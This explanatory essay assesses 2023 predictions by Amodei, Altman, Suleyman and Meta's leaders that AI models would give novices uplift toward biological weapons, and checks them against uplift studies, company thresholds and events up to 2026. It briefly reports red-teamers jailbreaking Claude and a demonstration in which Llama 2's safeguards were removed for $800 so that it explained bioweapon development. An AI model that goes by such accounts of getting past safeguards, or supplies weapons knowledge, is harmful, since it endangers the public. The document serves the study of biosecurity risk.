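# AI company leaders' 2023 predictions of biological weapons risk, scored against what happened by 2026

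## What is weapons uplift, and how do companies test for it?

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks. In 2025 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, turned on safeguards designed for that danger, though both companies said they had not established that their models posed it. Observers disagree about whether the safeguards bear out the warning, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as a model helping someone make a weapon and how to tell whether it has.

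The models are large language models, which power chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussion of laboratory work, and they answer many hard biology questions correctly. A university library holds most of the same facts, so the worry is what a model adds to them.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with what they could do without it. A figure for uplift means little until one knows who receives the help and what that person would otherwise have had. Some invented numbers show how much turns on this. Suppose that several kinds of people attempt the same difficult laboratory project for a year, with these chances of success out of 100:

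| | Textbooks only | Internet without AI | Expert adviser | Internet plus an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Trained biologist | 20 | 30 | 40 | 36 |
| State programme with its own experts | 90 | 90 | 90 | 91 |

The novice is eight times as likely to succeed with the model as with a shelf of textbooks, and four times as likely as with the internet, but would do better still with an expert adviser. Compared with the internet, the model adds six points to the chance of success for both the novice and the trained biologist, but for the biologist that is an improvement of only a fifth. The state programme gains one point. All of these figures describe the same model, and somebody could quote any of them as "the uplift".

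In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect state programmes to gain proportionally less from AI because they are already highly capable. They add that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced equipment are available to use it.

In weapons uplift research, a novice is generally someone with at most a basic science education and no specialist training in the weapon-relevant field, but studies apply different criteria. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) admitted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of its participants came from biological fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recruited ten people from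 subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 with technical backgrounds who could program. A result for one of these groups may not hold for the other.

The baseline, meaning what a person could do without AI, is also hard to measure because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. To keep AI out, Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, and Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group switch to a search view that leaves out Google's AI summaries.

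### Why written information is not enough

Much of what a working biologist knows is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing something or watching someone else do it, and can't easily write down. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we can know more than we can tell". Some tacit knowledge could be written down but never has been, such as a step that everyone in a laboratory performs and no protocol mentions. Some is manual and visual skill that comes with practice. Some is spread across a group. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) cites studies of the American, Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, where each stage of the work required people with different expertise.

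Jefferson and colleagues offer an analogy with aircraft. Engineers assemble planes from well-understood parts by systematic methods, but that does not mean a member of the public could build and fly one. They also cite observers of iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduate teams engineer biological systems with considerable guidance from senior academics. One student who had hoped to learn some laboratory work still gave up after a few weeks, because the project left too little time to master the basics.

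The height of this barrier is disputed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which all eight participants did surprisingly well on fairly basic protocols, including those who had only the internet. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to prove much, but Hong and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale. In their study, 55% of the internet-only novices succeeded at growing cells in culture, a task that experts had expected most beginners to fail. Participants with and without AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that demonstrations can convey some tacit knowledge that text cannot. If the barrier is lower than experts thought, novices are closer to dangerous competence, but an AI model also has less to add.

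### Four kinds of evidence

Companies and outside researchers test for uplift in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest and, roughly, from least to most expensive.

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions that researchers give to the model alone. Good ones are designed to test more than textbook facts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two models that anyone can download, describes a multiple-choice test that the company wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published, so that no model could have been trained on the answers. Some of the answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among biologists with doctorates, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Chan and colleagues report that on another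 test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%.

Scores like these are much better evidence of what a model can do than of what a person could do with its help. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using the same models, so much of the ability measured by question tests did not reach the user.

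In expert red teaming, specialists question a model at length and try to draw harmful output from it. They use an unmitigated model, one without the safeguards of the public version, to learn the worst it can do. They can follow up on vague replies and judge whether the model's errors would make a real project fail. Anthropic (2023) relied on such work when it judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, sometimes gave information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much risk. This method has no comparison group, and the experts already know what a good answer looks like, so it produces an informed opinion about uplift rather than a measurement.

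Planning trials compare people who have AI help with people who don't. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the group with Claude 4 models scored much higher. Chan and colleagues cite two earlier trials with weaker models, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research institute RAND, neither of which found a significant difference. In a similar trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices worked for up to 13 hours on biology problems that they could solve at a computer, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

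Planning trials don't test whether people can keep cells alive or find out why a step failed, and Anthropic calls its own "imperfect proxies". The strongest evidence therefore comes from testing novices in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together stand in for producing a virus, using a harmless substitute and no human guidance. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

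The computer-based trial and the laboratory trial appeared in the same month and used the same generation of models. A reader could conclude from the first that models quadruple what novices can do, and from the second that they change nothing. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the studies measure different activities. Even the laboratory trial fell well short of making a weapon, since the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks that participants didn't have to combine. No ethical experiment could have participants make a weapon, so every estimate of weapons uplift involves some extrapolation.

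### How the companies define "too much"

A company that tests its own models has to decide beforehand which results would require it to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) uses the term "capability threshold" for "a prespecified level of AI capability" at which the existing safeguards are no longer enough and the company promises stronger ones.

The document revised a policy that Anthropic had first issued in September 2023, eight weeks after Amodei's testimony. The original version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for a model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with what "search engines and textbooks" already allowed. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline. Otherwise, each company could have excused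 a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced general language about risk with a threshold that specifies who receives the help and what it achieves. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The test compares what attackers could do "with full model access versus 2023-level online resources". Anthropic assumes that the attackers have money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

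The baseline is fixed at 2023 because one that moved with the internet would rise with each new model, and a large increase in danger could then pass as a series of small ones. But participants can't be tested with the internet as it was in 2023, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison is "hard to make in practice". It also says it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it treats its list of the exact capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards as sensitive, so outsiders have to trust its judgment of what "significantly" means.

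Anthropic has kept revising its thresholds. In March 2025 it added one for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, according to the policy's public record of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds almost word for word, but confines it to chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model would meet a separate threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The suggested baseline for that threshold is a world with the best AI models of 2023.

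The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) calls its corresponding threshold "High". A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Counterfactual assistance means help beyond what novices could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A High model needs strong safeguards before release. The higher threshold, "Critical", is for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that could carry out the whole process with no human involved. OpenAI promises to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

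Neither company attaches a number to its threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the second version, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection also applies to Anthropic's "significantly". It is serious because a model that turned one novice in ten thousand into a threat would call for a very different response from one that did so for every novice.

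### Reached, not reached, cannot be ruled out

A company may conclude that a model has reached a threshold or that it falls clearly short. If the evidence is too weak to decide, the company says that it cannot rule the capability out.

The laboratory trial shows how a test can lead to this last verdict, "cannot be ruled out." Pooling all their tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result would place the models of mid-2025 below a threshold set at a tripling of success, but it could not rule out that they had crossed one set at a doubling. The range also includes values below 1, so the trial does not establish that the models helped at all.

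Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it would still be unable to rule out the risk. A company can therefore apply stronger safeguards because it has found a danger or, as a precaution, because it cannot rule one out. Anthropic described its May 2025 decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary". In 2026, OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

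A company's verdict depends on its tests as much as on the model. A company can become unable to rule out a danger because its model has improved, or because the model now passes every test the company has and no harder one exists. A larger laboratory trial could shift the verdict either way even if the model stayed the same.

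## What did Dario Amodei predict in 2023, and on what evidence?

Amodei made his prediction before any of these thresholds existed and before anyone had published a controlled trial of uplift. He testified on 25 July 2023 to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that was seeking principles for regulating AI. Over the next two weeks, he or his company repeated the warning in answers to senators, in a post on Anthropic's website and on a podcast. The period of two to three years hardly changed between versions, but the strength of the claim varied, and only some versions included the condition attached to it.

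### The wording, from July to August

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Amodei divided AI risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term. Short-term risks, such as misinformation, were already present or about to be. Long-term risks came from highly autonomous systems, and he gave no date for them. He most wanted the senators to think about the medium-term risks, which he expected in two to three years. Among these, he worried about misuse in cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry, "and especially biology".

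Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. He wrote that the AI systems of 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems of two to three years later, he saw "a substantial risk" that they would supply all the missing knowledge unless suitable guardrails prevented it. Many more people might then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

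That is a claim about how likely models are to have a certain ability if nobody restrains them. Amodei did not predict that anyone would use it. He was less careful elsewhere in the document, where he left out the condition. His introduction warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" within two to three years, and he defined medium-term risks as "those we will face".

At the hearing, Amodei read a shorter version, which appears in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He kept the extrapolation and the "substantial risk" but left out the condition about guardrails. He also said the models would be "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", whereas the written version covered only who might have the technical capability. A moment later he mentioned that Anthropic had put mitigations into its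 own models, so an attentive listener could have inferred the missing condition.

Amodei spoke even more loosely when answering questions. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked about countermeasures, Amodei referred to biological risks that "are likely to come in 2 to 3 years". "Likely" is stronger than "substantial risk", which could describe a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. But he was speaking off the cuff, and he literally said that a risk was likely to arrive, which is an odd thing to assign a probability to. He told Senator Josh Hawley that new chip factories would take perhaps five to seven years, which was too slow because "some of these very scary applications" were two to three years away.

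Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately. Amodei called for compulsory testing and gave dates to draw attention to the biological risks: "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." Those calendar years span a longer period than "two to three years", which, counted from the hearing, runs from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. It is also unclear whether he was predicting when dangerous models would arrive or setting a deadline for restraining them. He repeated the condition in his next sentence, predicting "a really bad time" unless there were limits on the uses of AI.

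The next day Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a post about the research behind the testimony. In it, Anthropic explicitly limited its concern to models without mitigations. It thought the risks might become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". The last five words suggest that Anthropic mainly meant the danger was near, not that it would arrive in a particular year, which matters for scoring the claim.

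On 8 August, in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei to make the warning more concrete. Amodei said that the trend across successive models "shows every sign" of leading to "a real problem" in two or three years. Patel brought up GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse, when Amodei worked there. Patel said that fear now looked "laughable" and that this one might too. Amodei replied that he had enormously more evidence this time but was still unsure: "I wouldn't say it's 100%. It could be 50-50."

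This is the only probability he gave in any of these statements, and he hedged it with "could be". It is reasonably consistent with the "substantial risk" in the written testimony, but hard to reconcile with "every sign", which he had said a few minutes earlier.

### The red-teaming study

Amodei's evidence came from a project that Anthropic had run over the previous six months. According to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that also worked with OpenAI, to spend more than 150 hours probing its model Claude. If that figure is a total of person-hours, it equals about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Anthropic's rule of thumb was at least 100 hours for such a project.

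Anthropic described the method only in outline. The experts first worked out which kinds of information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. They then questioned the model through a private interface that lacked the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. They also learned to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its training to refuse, so it evidently still had some safeguards of its own. Anthropic developed quantitative evaluations during the project but did not publish the questions or the scores.

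In its summary of the results, Anthropic reported that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas but frequently in others. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. It judged that a model without mitigations could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

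Gryphon's head gave more detail to a different Senate forum in December. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, wrote that his staff had prepared several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that might stop an attacker. They asked each question at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly some of the time, and a few of the critical ones nearly always.

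In the test most useful for forecasting, Casagrande's team worked with the developers to ask more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the models that simulated performance from several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse than the current ones. Casagrande wrote that if the team had done its study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low. He also wrote that a year after the study, models that could truly help an attacker might already be available. He was more pessimistic than Amodei, who saw only "some chance" of this in 2024.

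Experts in the field provided real evidence that models were getting better at relevant questions, but there was much less evidence of uplift. Nobody in the study attempted the same work with a search engine alone, so Anthropic's statement that models could help more than the internet was based on expert judgment. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, and called it "very important". Casagrande considered the lack of a large enough comparison "a major shortcoming".

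He did have early results from RAND's planning trial, on which Gryphon had collaborated. Teams with a language model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but they did no better on the science, where Amodei's missing pieces were. Casagrande said this may have been because the models made too many errors or because the participants did not yet know how to use them. RAND's finished study reported no significant difference between plans made with and without a model. Anthropic got a different result from its own trials in 2025 and cited improvements in models since a 2023 experiment with a similar design.

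Outsiders could not check the 2023 findings. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said the officials he had already briefed found the results "disquieting". Anthropic declined to tell Semafor anything more. In *Propaganda or Science*, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn reviewed the biological evidence in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. The blogger found that Anthropic's statements were the paper's best evidence, and that they rested on data nobody outside the company could see. The point about data access was slightly unfair, since Gryphon had done much of the work and later described it. But Gryphon was a paid contractor, and it didn't publish scores either.

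Keeping the questions and answers secret is easy to defend, because together they might amount to a guide, but the case for withholding the scores is weaker. Casagrande told the Senate how many questions his team had asked and how often, apparently without harm, and the percentage of correct answers for each generation of model would have revealed little more. The two-to-three-year estimate depends on how steep the trend was, which nobody else could tell without those percentages.

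### From some of the steps to all of them

Amodei explained his reasoning most fully to Patel. He said that planning an attack is a long process, and that a frightening answer from a chatbot usually contains nothing that a search engine wouldn't find. He was concerned about what he called the missing steps. The knowledge needed for these steps is scattered across many textbooks or, like knowing why a laboratory procedure failed, isn't in any textbook. In 2023 the models usually couldn't supply this knowledge. Even when they could, they sometimes made things up, which he said was "the thing that's keeping us safe".

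Amodei expected models that sometimes answered hard biology questions correctly to become reliable, because he had seen this happen with other skills. Language models improve at arithmetic before they start getting sums right. Researchers can see the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer climb from one in a million to one in a thousand, long before a larger version succeeds and the skill seems to appear suddenly. On this view, a model that occasionally answers a hard biology question correctly is partway through a similar improvement. Amodei said he had seen many such "groks", a programmers' word for the moment when a model masters a skill, and believed that another was under way.

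Amodei also expected models to become capable in biology early because, he said, discoveries there require a great deal of knowledge, which the models already had, while a discovery in physics may take hard thinking and a formula. The models weren't yet skilled enough to put that knowledge together, but he thought they were "just on the cusp".

Casagrande's results fit this picture, since models that answered almost every question correctly some of the time had at least some ability on each. Still, the examples of past groks include only abilities that did arrive, recalled by someone who was there at the time. Amodei conceded in the same interview that "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict", and compared the problem to forecasting the weather on a particular day when only the averages are predictable. He could therefore have been right about the direction of progress but far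 off on the date.

Supplying "all the missing pieces" is also much harder than supplying most of them. Anthropic noted that causing harm often means stringing together many accurate pieces of information. If a project has ten hard steps and one mistake ruins everything, a model that is right half the time at each step would get someone through all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per step, the success rate is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. A model can therefore look impressive on single questions but be nearly useless for the whole project, then become useful after a seemingly modest improvement. This calculation exaggerates the effect of errors, because a real user could ask again or notice that something had failed. But novices, the people Amodei feared the models would empower, are the least likely to notice.

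The most fundamental objection concerns tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University who has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, told Semafor that people tend to assume new technologies will develop in a "linear and straightforward" way and forget the difficulties of those who have to use them. She thought an AI model might take over some of the specialists' work but could not replace the wisdom that comes from working in a laboratory.

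She and Amodei agreed that much of the important knowledge is not in books, but they disagreed about how much of it a model could put into words. A chatbot can give advice on a failed experiment, and a virologist confirmed for Casagrande's team that the models were already doing this at a high level. But a chatbot cannot give a novice a steady hand. Even if Amodei's extrapolation came true for all the knowledge that can be put into words, a novice might still be unable to do the work. The 2023 study could not settle this because nobody in it did any lab work.

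### What the growth figures imply

The testimony also included some arithmetic about the pace of AI. Amodei wrote that one can roughly measure the "power or intelligence" of a system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each. The number of chips was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. A doubling every two years is the same as multiplying by 1.41 every year, so the figures combine as follows:

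| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, growth per year | 2× | 5× |
| Chip speed, growth per year | 1.41× | 2× |
| Algorithms, growth per year | 2× | 2× |
| All three together, per year | 5.7× | 20× |
| After two years | 32× | 400× |
| After three years | 181× | 8,000× |

The high end was plausible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Senate that the computation going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, the same rate that Amodei's upper figures for chips and chip speed give. But the range is very wide, with the high end after three years 250 times the low end after two.

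Amodei told Patel that a model gets predictably better at guessing the next word of a text as it scales. The returns diminish, and each further step takes roughly ten times the resources. A model with 8,000 times the resources is therefore not 8,000 times as intelligent, though the testimony's phrase might suggest it is. It makes more sense to count tenfold increases. Growth of 32 times is about one and a half of them, and growth of 8,000 times is nearly four.

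Suppose, using made-up numbers for illustration, that a 2023 model reliably supplied 40% of the missing pieces and that every tenfold increase in resources added 15 percentage points. A model would then supply 63% two years later at the low end of Amodei's range, and almost 99% three years later at the high end. His testimony therefore doesn't settle whether a novice would still lack more than a third of the missing pieces or almost none.

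The growth figures give good reason to expect that the models of 2025 and 2026 would be considerably better than Claude 2, and better at biology too, since larger models had done better on the biology questions. Predicting a date also requires knowing how much biological ability improves with each increase in scale, and how much of that ability a novice would need to succeed. Anthropic may have had an estimate of the first in its unpublished evaluations, but nobody had measured the second.

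### How a risk became a forecast of weapons

In his opening remarks, before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that several witnesses had "put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. He had read Amodei's written testimony, but he left out the upper end of its two-to-three-year range, the phrase "substantial risk" and the caveat about guardrails.

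Reporters made similar cuts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with a warning that AI was "much closer than anticipated" to surpassing human intelligence "and even helping to produce weapons of mass destruction". The next paragraph described only a "possibility" that AI would make biological weapons easier to produce, and it gave no dates and did not mention what might prevent this. The Washington Times (2023) began with an unqualified prediction that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". It did not report until the fifth paragraph that Amodei had spoken of a substantial risk of AI systems filling in missing pieces.

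The Washington Post's report, which the Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted as *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, kept the word "could". It said Amodei feared that people could use AI to create "dangerous virus strains and other bioweapons in as little as two years", which emphasised the short end of his range. Further down, it said he "predicted that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons" within two or three years. The Post also reported that sceptics suspected hype about AI helps companies sell it. Amodei's recommendations don't fit that motive well, since he told the senators that rigorous safety standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

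Amodei's written testimony was about whether models would be able to supply knowledge, but these reports turned it into a prediction about weapons. For a weapon to result, someone would also have to want one, get past the safeguards, obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. A reader of the opening lines in Bloomberg or the Washington Times would expect weapons by 2026 and count their absence against Amodei, although his written testimony did not forecast them.

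In the autumn, The Stack's *OpenAI, peers warn in Red Team report that AI could support "misuse"* attributed the same finding to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic had founded that summer with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The article kept the proviso about mitigations but gave the time frame as "within 36 months" instead of "two to three years". The new wording sounds more exact, but it covers any time from the first month on.

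Fox News quoted Amodei most faithfully, printing his key sentence from the hearing in full. Its report still didn't mention the guardrails condition, because he had left it out when he spoke.

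## What did other company leaders and outside forecasters predict?

Ten weeks before Amodei testified, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also mentioned biological dangers to the same Senate subcommittee. Other technology leaders discussed them that autumn. Unlike Amodei, Altman and the others gave no checkable date for when these dangers would arrive. Meta's leaders doubted that the models available then added any danger.

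### Altman and Suleyman

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law should define the AI systems it covers. Altman said that the easiest method would be to count the computation that goes into a model, but that he would prefer to list dangerous capabilities. When Ossoff asked which ones, Altman wanted to send a considered answer later. Ossoff pressed him, and he gave two examples, a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and "a model that could help create novel biological agents".

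Altman was suggesting where to draw a legal line, and he didn't say when a model might cross it. Speaking to a reporter after the hearing, he gave AI that could design novel pathogens as an example of "scary AI", again without a date (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*). Biology does not seem to have been his main concern. When Senator Blumenthal asked for his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. After another witness complained that he had dodged the question, he said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, which "could happen in a lot of different ways".

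Altman was also describing a different event from Amodei. He was talking about a novel agent, one that nobody has made before, whereas the missing steps that worried Amodei could just as well be part of an attack with a known agent. OpenAI's later framework sets separate thresholds for the two, High for known threats and Critical for new ones. If Altman had given a date, it would therefore have been for something harder than what Amodei described.

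Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, but by 2023 he had left Google to run a start-up called Inflection AI. His views therefore don't show what Google DeepMind's leaders thought, and without their views we can't tell what the industry as a whole believed. In September 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that AI "clearly lowers the barrier to entry" for someone developing a dangerous compound or pathogen. He said a model could coach such a person through technical problems in the laboratory. This claim about the present sounds bolder than Amodei's statement that the models of 2023 helped "incompletely and unreliably", but Suleyman added that the knowledge was already all over the web. He didn't think Meta had materially increased the risk of catastrophe by releasing Llama 2, a language model that anyone can download.

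Different parts of the interview suggest that Suleyman expected the danger immediately, within two years or in the 2030s. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people misusing AI was a worry for the next couple of years, while AI escaping human control was a worry for ten years or more from now. Suleyman replied, "That's definitely my take." Wiblin later said that current models were not really any help in designing a bioweapon but might make a substantial difference in 10 or 15 years, so restrictions on releasing them ought to start now. Suleyman called this "totally correct", though he was probably agreeing with the policy and not the number of years. None of these passages is a forecast about biology in his own words, so they can't be scored. The Independent's *AI can help generate synthetic viruses and spark pandemics* quotes him describing, on another podcast, a "darkest scenario" in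 which people experiment with engineered pathogens and make them more transmissible or lethal. That remark has no date attached, so it can't be scored either.

Suleyman expected companies to be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. Amodei's growth rates imply an increase of between 181 and 8,000 times over the same period. The two men therefore expected AI to advance at roughly the same pace, but only Amodei used that pace to predict a date for biological attacks.

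By November, Semafor was describing AI-assisted bioterrorism as a top concern at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But its reporter wrote that there was not yet enough evidence that language models would increase the risk, especially compared with a search engine.

### Meta's objection

Meta's case centred on the same comparison with a search engine. On 13 September 2023 a group of senators held a closed forum on AI with the heads of the large technology companies. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023), Meta's chief executive, agreed that Congress should "support innovation and safeguards". He was also defending Meta's practice of letting people download its models, which puts the models beyond the company's control.

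Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, told the meeting that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 in a few hours for only $800, and that the model had then explained how to develop a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find the same material online, according to two anonymous people who described the meeting to a reporter for a story in the Press Herald. Meta declined to comment. Zuckerberg gave no date, and a second-hand account of one retort is weak evidence of what he believed about future models.

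The retort was a fair reply to Harris. He had no comparison group, and getting an alarming answer from a chatbot doesn't show that the answer is correct or better than what a search would find. Amodei had said much the same to Patel a month earlier. But the retort wasn't an answer to Amodei's own argument, which was about steps that people can't find by searching. Harris's demonstration also mattered for Amodei's prediction, however good the instructions were. If someone can remove a downloadable model's guardrails for $800, Amodei's condition about guardrails is very hard to meet for such models. Suleyman had told Wiblin that removing them was "pretty hard" and took significant expertise. He thought it would be even harder to restore dangerous knowledge that a company had left out of the training data.

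Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained the company's reasoning at greater length to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence six days after the forum. The committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records his testimony. Speaking about harm in general, he said that language models had been open to the public for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". For Llama 2, Meta had filtered the most toxic material out of the training data, and a separate team had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. Meta had also let outside hackers attack it and offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses. Such a track record is reassuring about the models it covers, but it is weak evidence about stronger ones.

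LeCun addressed biological weapons in an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, just after RAND had published its planning trial. He summarised the result by asking how much easier current systems made it to come up with a recipe for a bioweapon: "And the answer is: it doesn't." He said that the models learn from public data and can't invent anything new, so they repeat approximately what they have read, "which means you can get it from Google".

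LeCun overstated RAND's result, since a small trial can find no significant difference even when there is a modest effect. Amodei expected models to gather facts that are public but scattered, and LeCun's argument about public data rules that out only if models can't put those facts together. LeCun believed something close to that. He told TIME that language models can't really reason, and can't plan anything they haven't been trained to plan.

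Elsewhere in the interview, LeCun said that "the vast majority of human knowledge is not expressed in text," and that a system that learns from text therefore lacks it. He was talking about common sense and the physical world, and did not apply the point to laboratory work, where it would have supported his case better than the argument he gave. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had raised that objection, about tacit knowledge, with Semafor two months before.

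On timing, he said only that "future systems are a different story", without saying how far in the future. He had told the Senate that AI might reach human-level intelligence in "a decade or two", adding that the number might be wrong, but he never said that help with biological weapons would have to wait for that. To counter dangerous future systems, he proposed spreading the technology widely so that well-intentioned people stay ahead: "it's my good AI against your bad AI". This may work for software, where a defender can find and repair a flaw quickly, but it is less comforting in biology, where the defence may involve manufacturing a vaccine and getting it to millions of people.

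Meta and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about the models of 2023 than the tone of their dispute suggests. Anthropic had called those models' effect "likely small today". LeCun saw no reason to regulate an effect that small, while Amodei focused on how quickly it was growing. Neither LeCun nor Zuckerberg predicted a different date for the danger, so they can't be scored on timing.

### OpenAI's forecast of June 2025

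Nearly two years after Amodei's testimony, OpenAI made a forecast comparable to his. On 18 June 2025, it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology". The company's best-known reasoning model at the time, o3, was still below that threshold.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. He gave no exact timeframe. Dataconomy reported that he posted the same expectation on X that day.

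Heidecke's concern was that novices would reproduce things "that experts already are very familiar with". He said the world had not yet reached the point where AI helped create completely unknown threats. So by OpenAI's own account, the capability that Altman had proposed as a legal threshold in 2023 had still not arrived two years later. Heidecke's forecast, like Amodei's, described what models could do without mitigations. He said the systems that detect misuse needed "near perfection", and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many.

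Heidecke's prediction was easier to make than Amodei's. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities during training, so Heidecke may well have had early results for the successors he was discussing. The company also builds the models, designs the tests and decides what counts as High. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and can't definitively predict real-world misuse.

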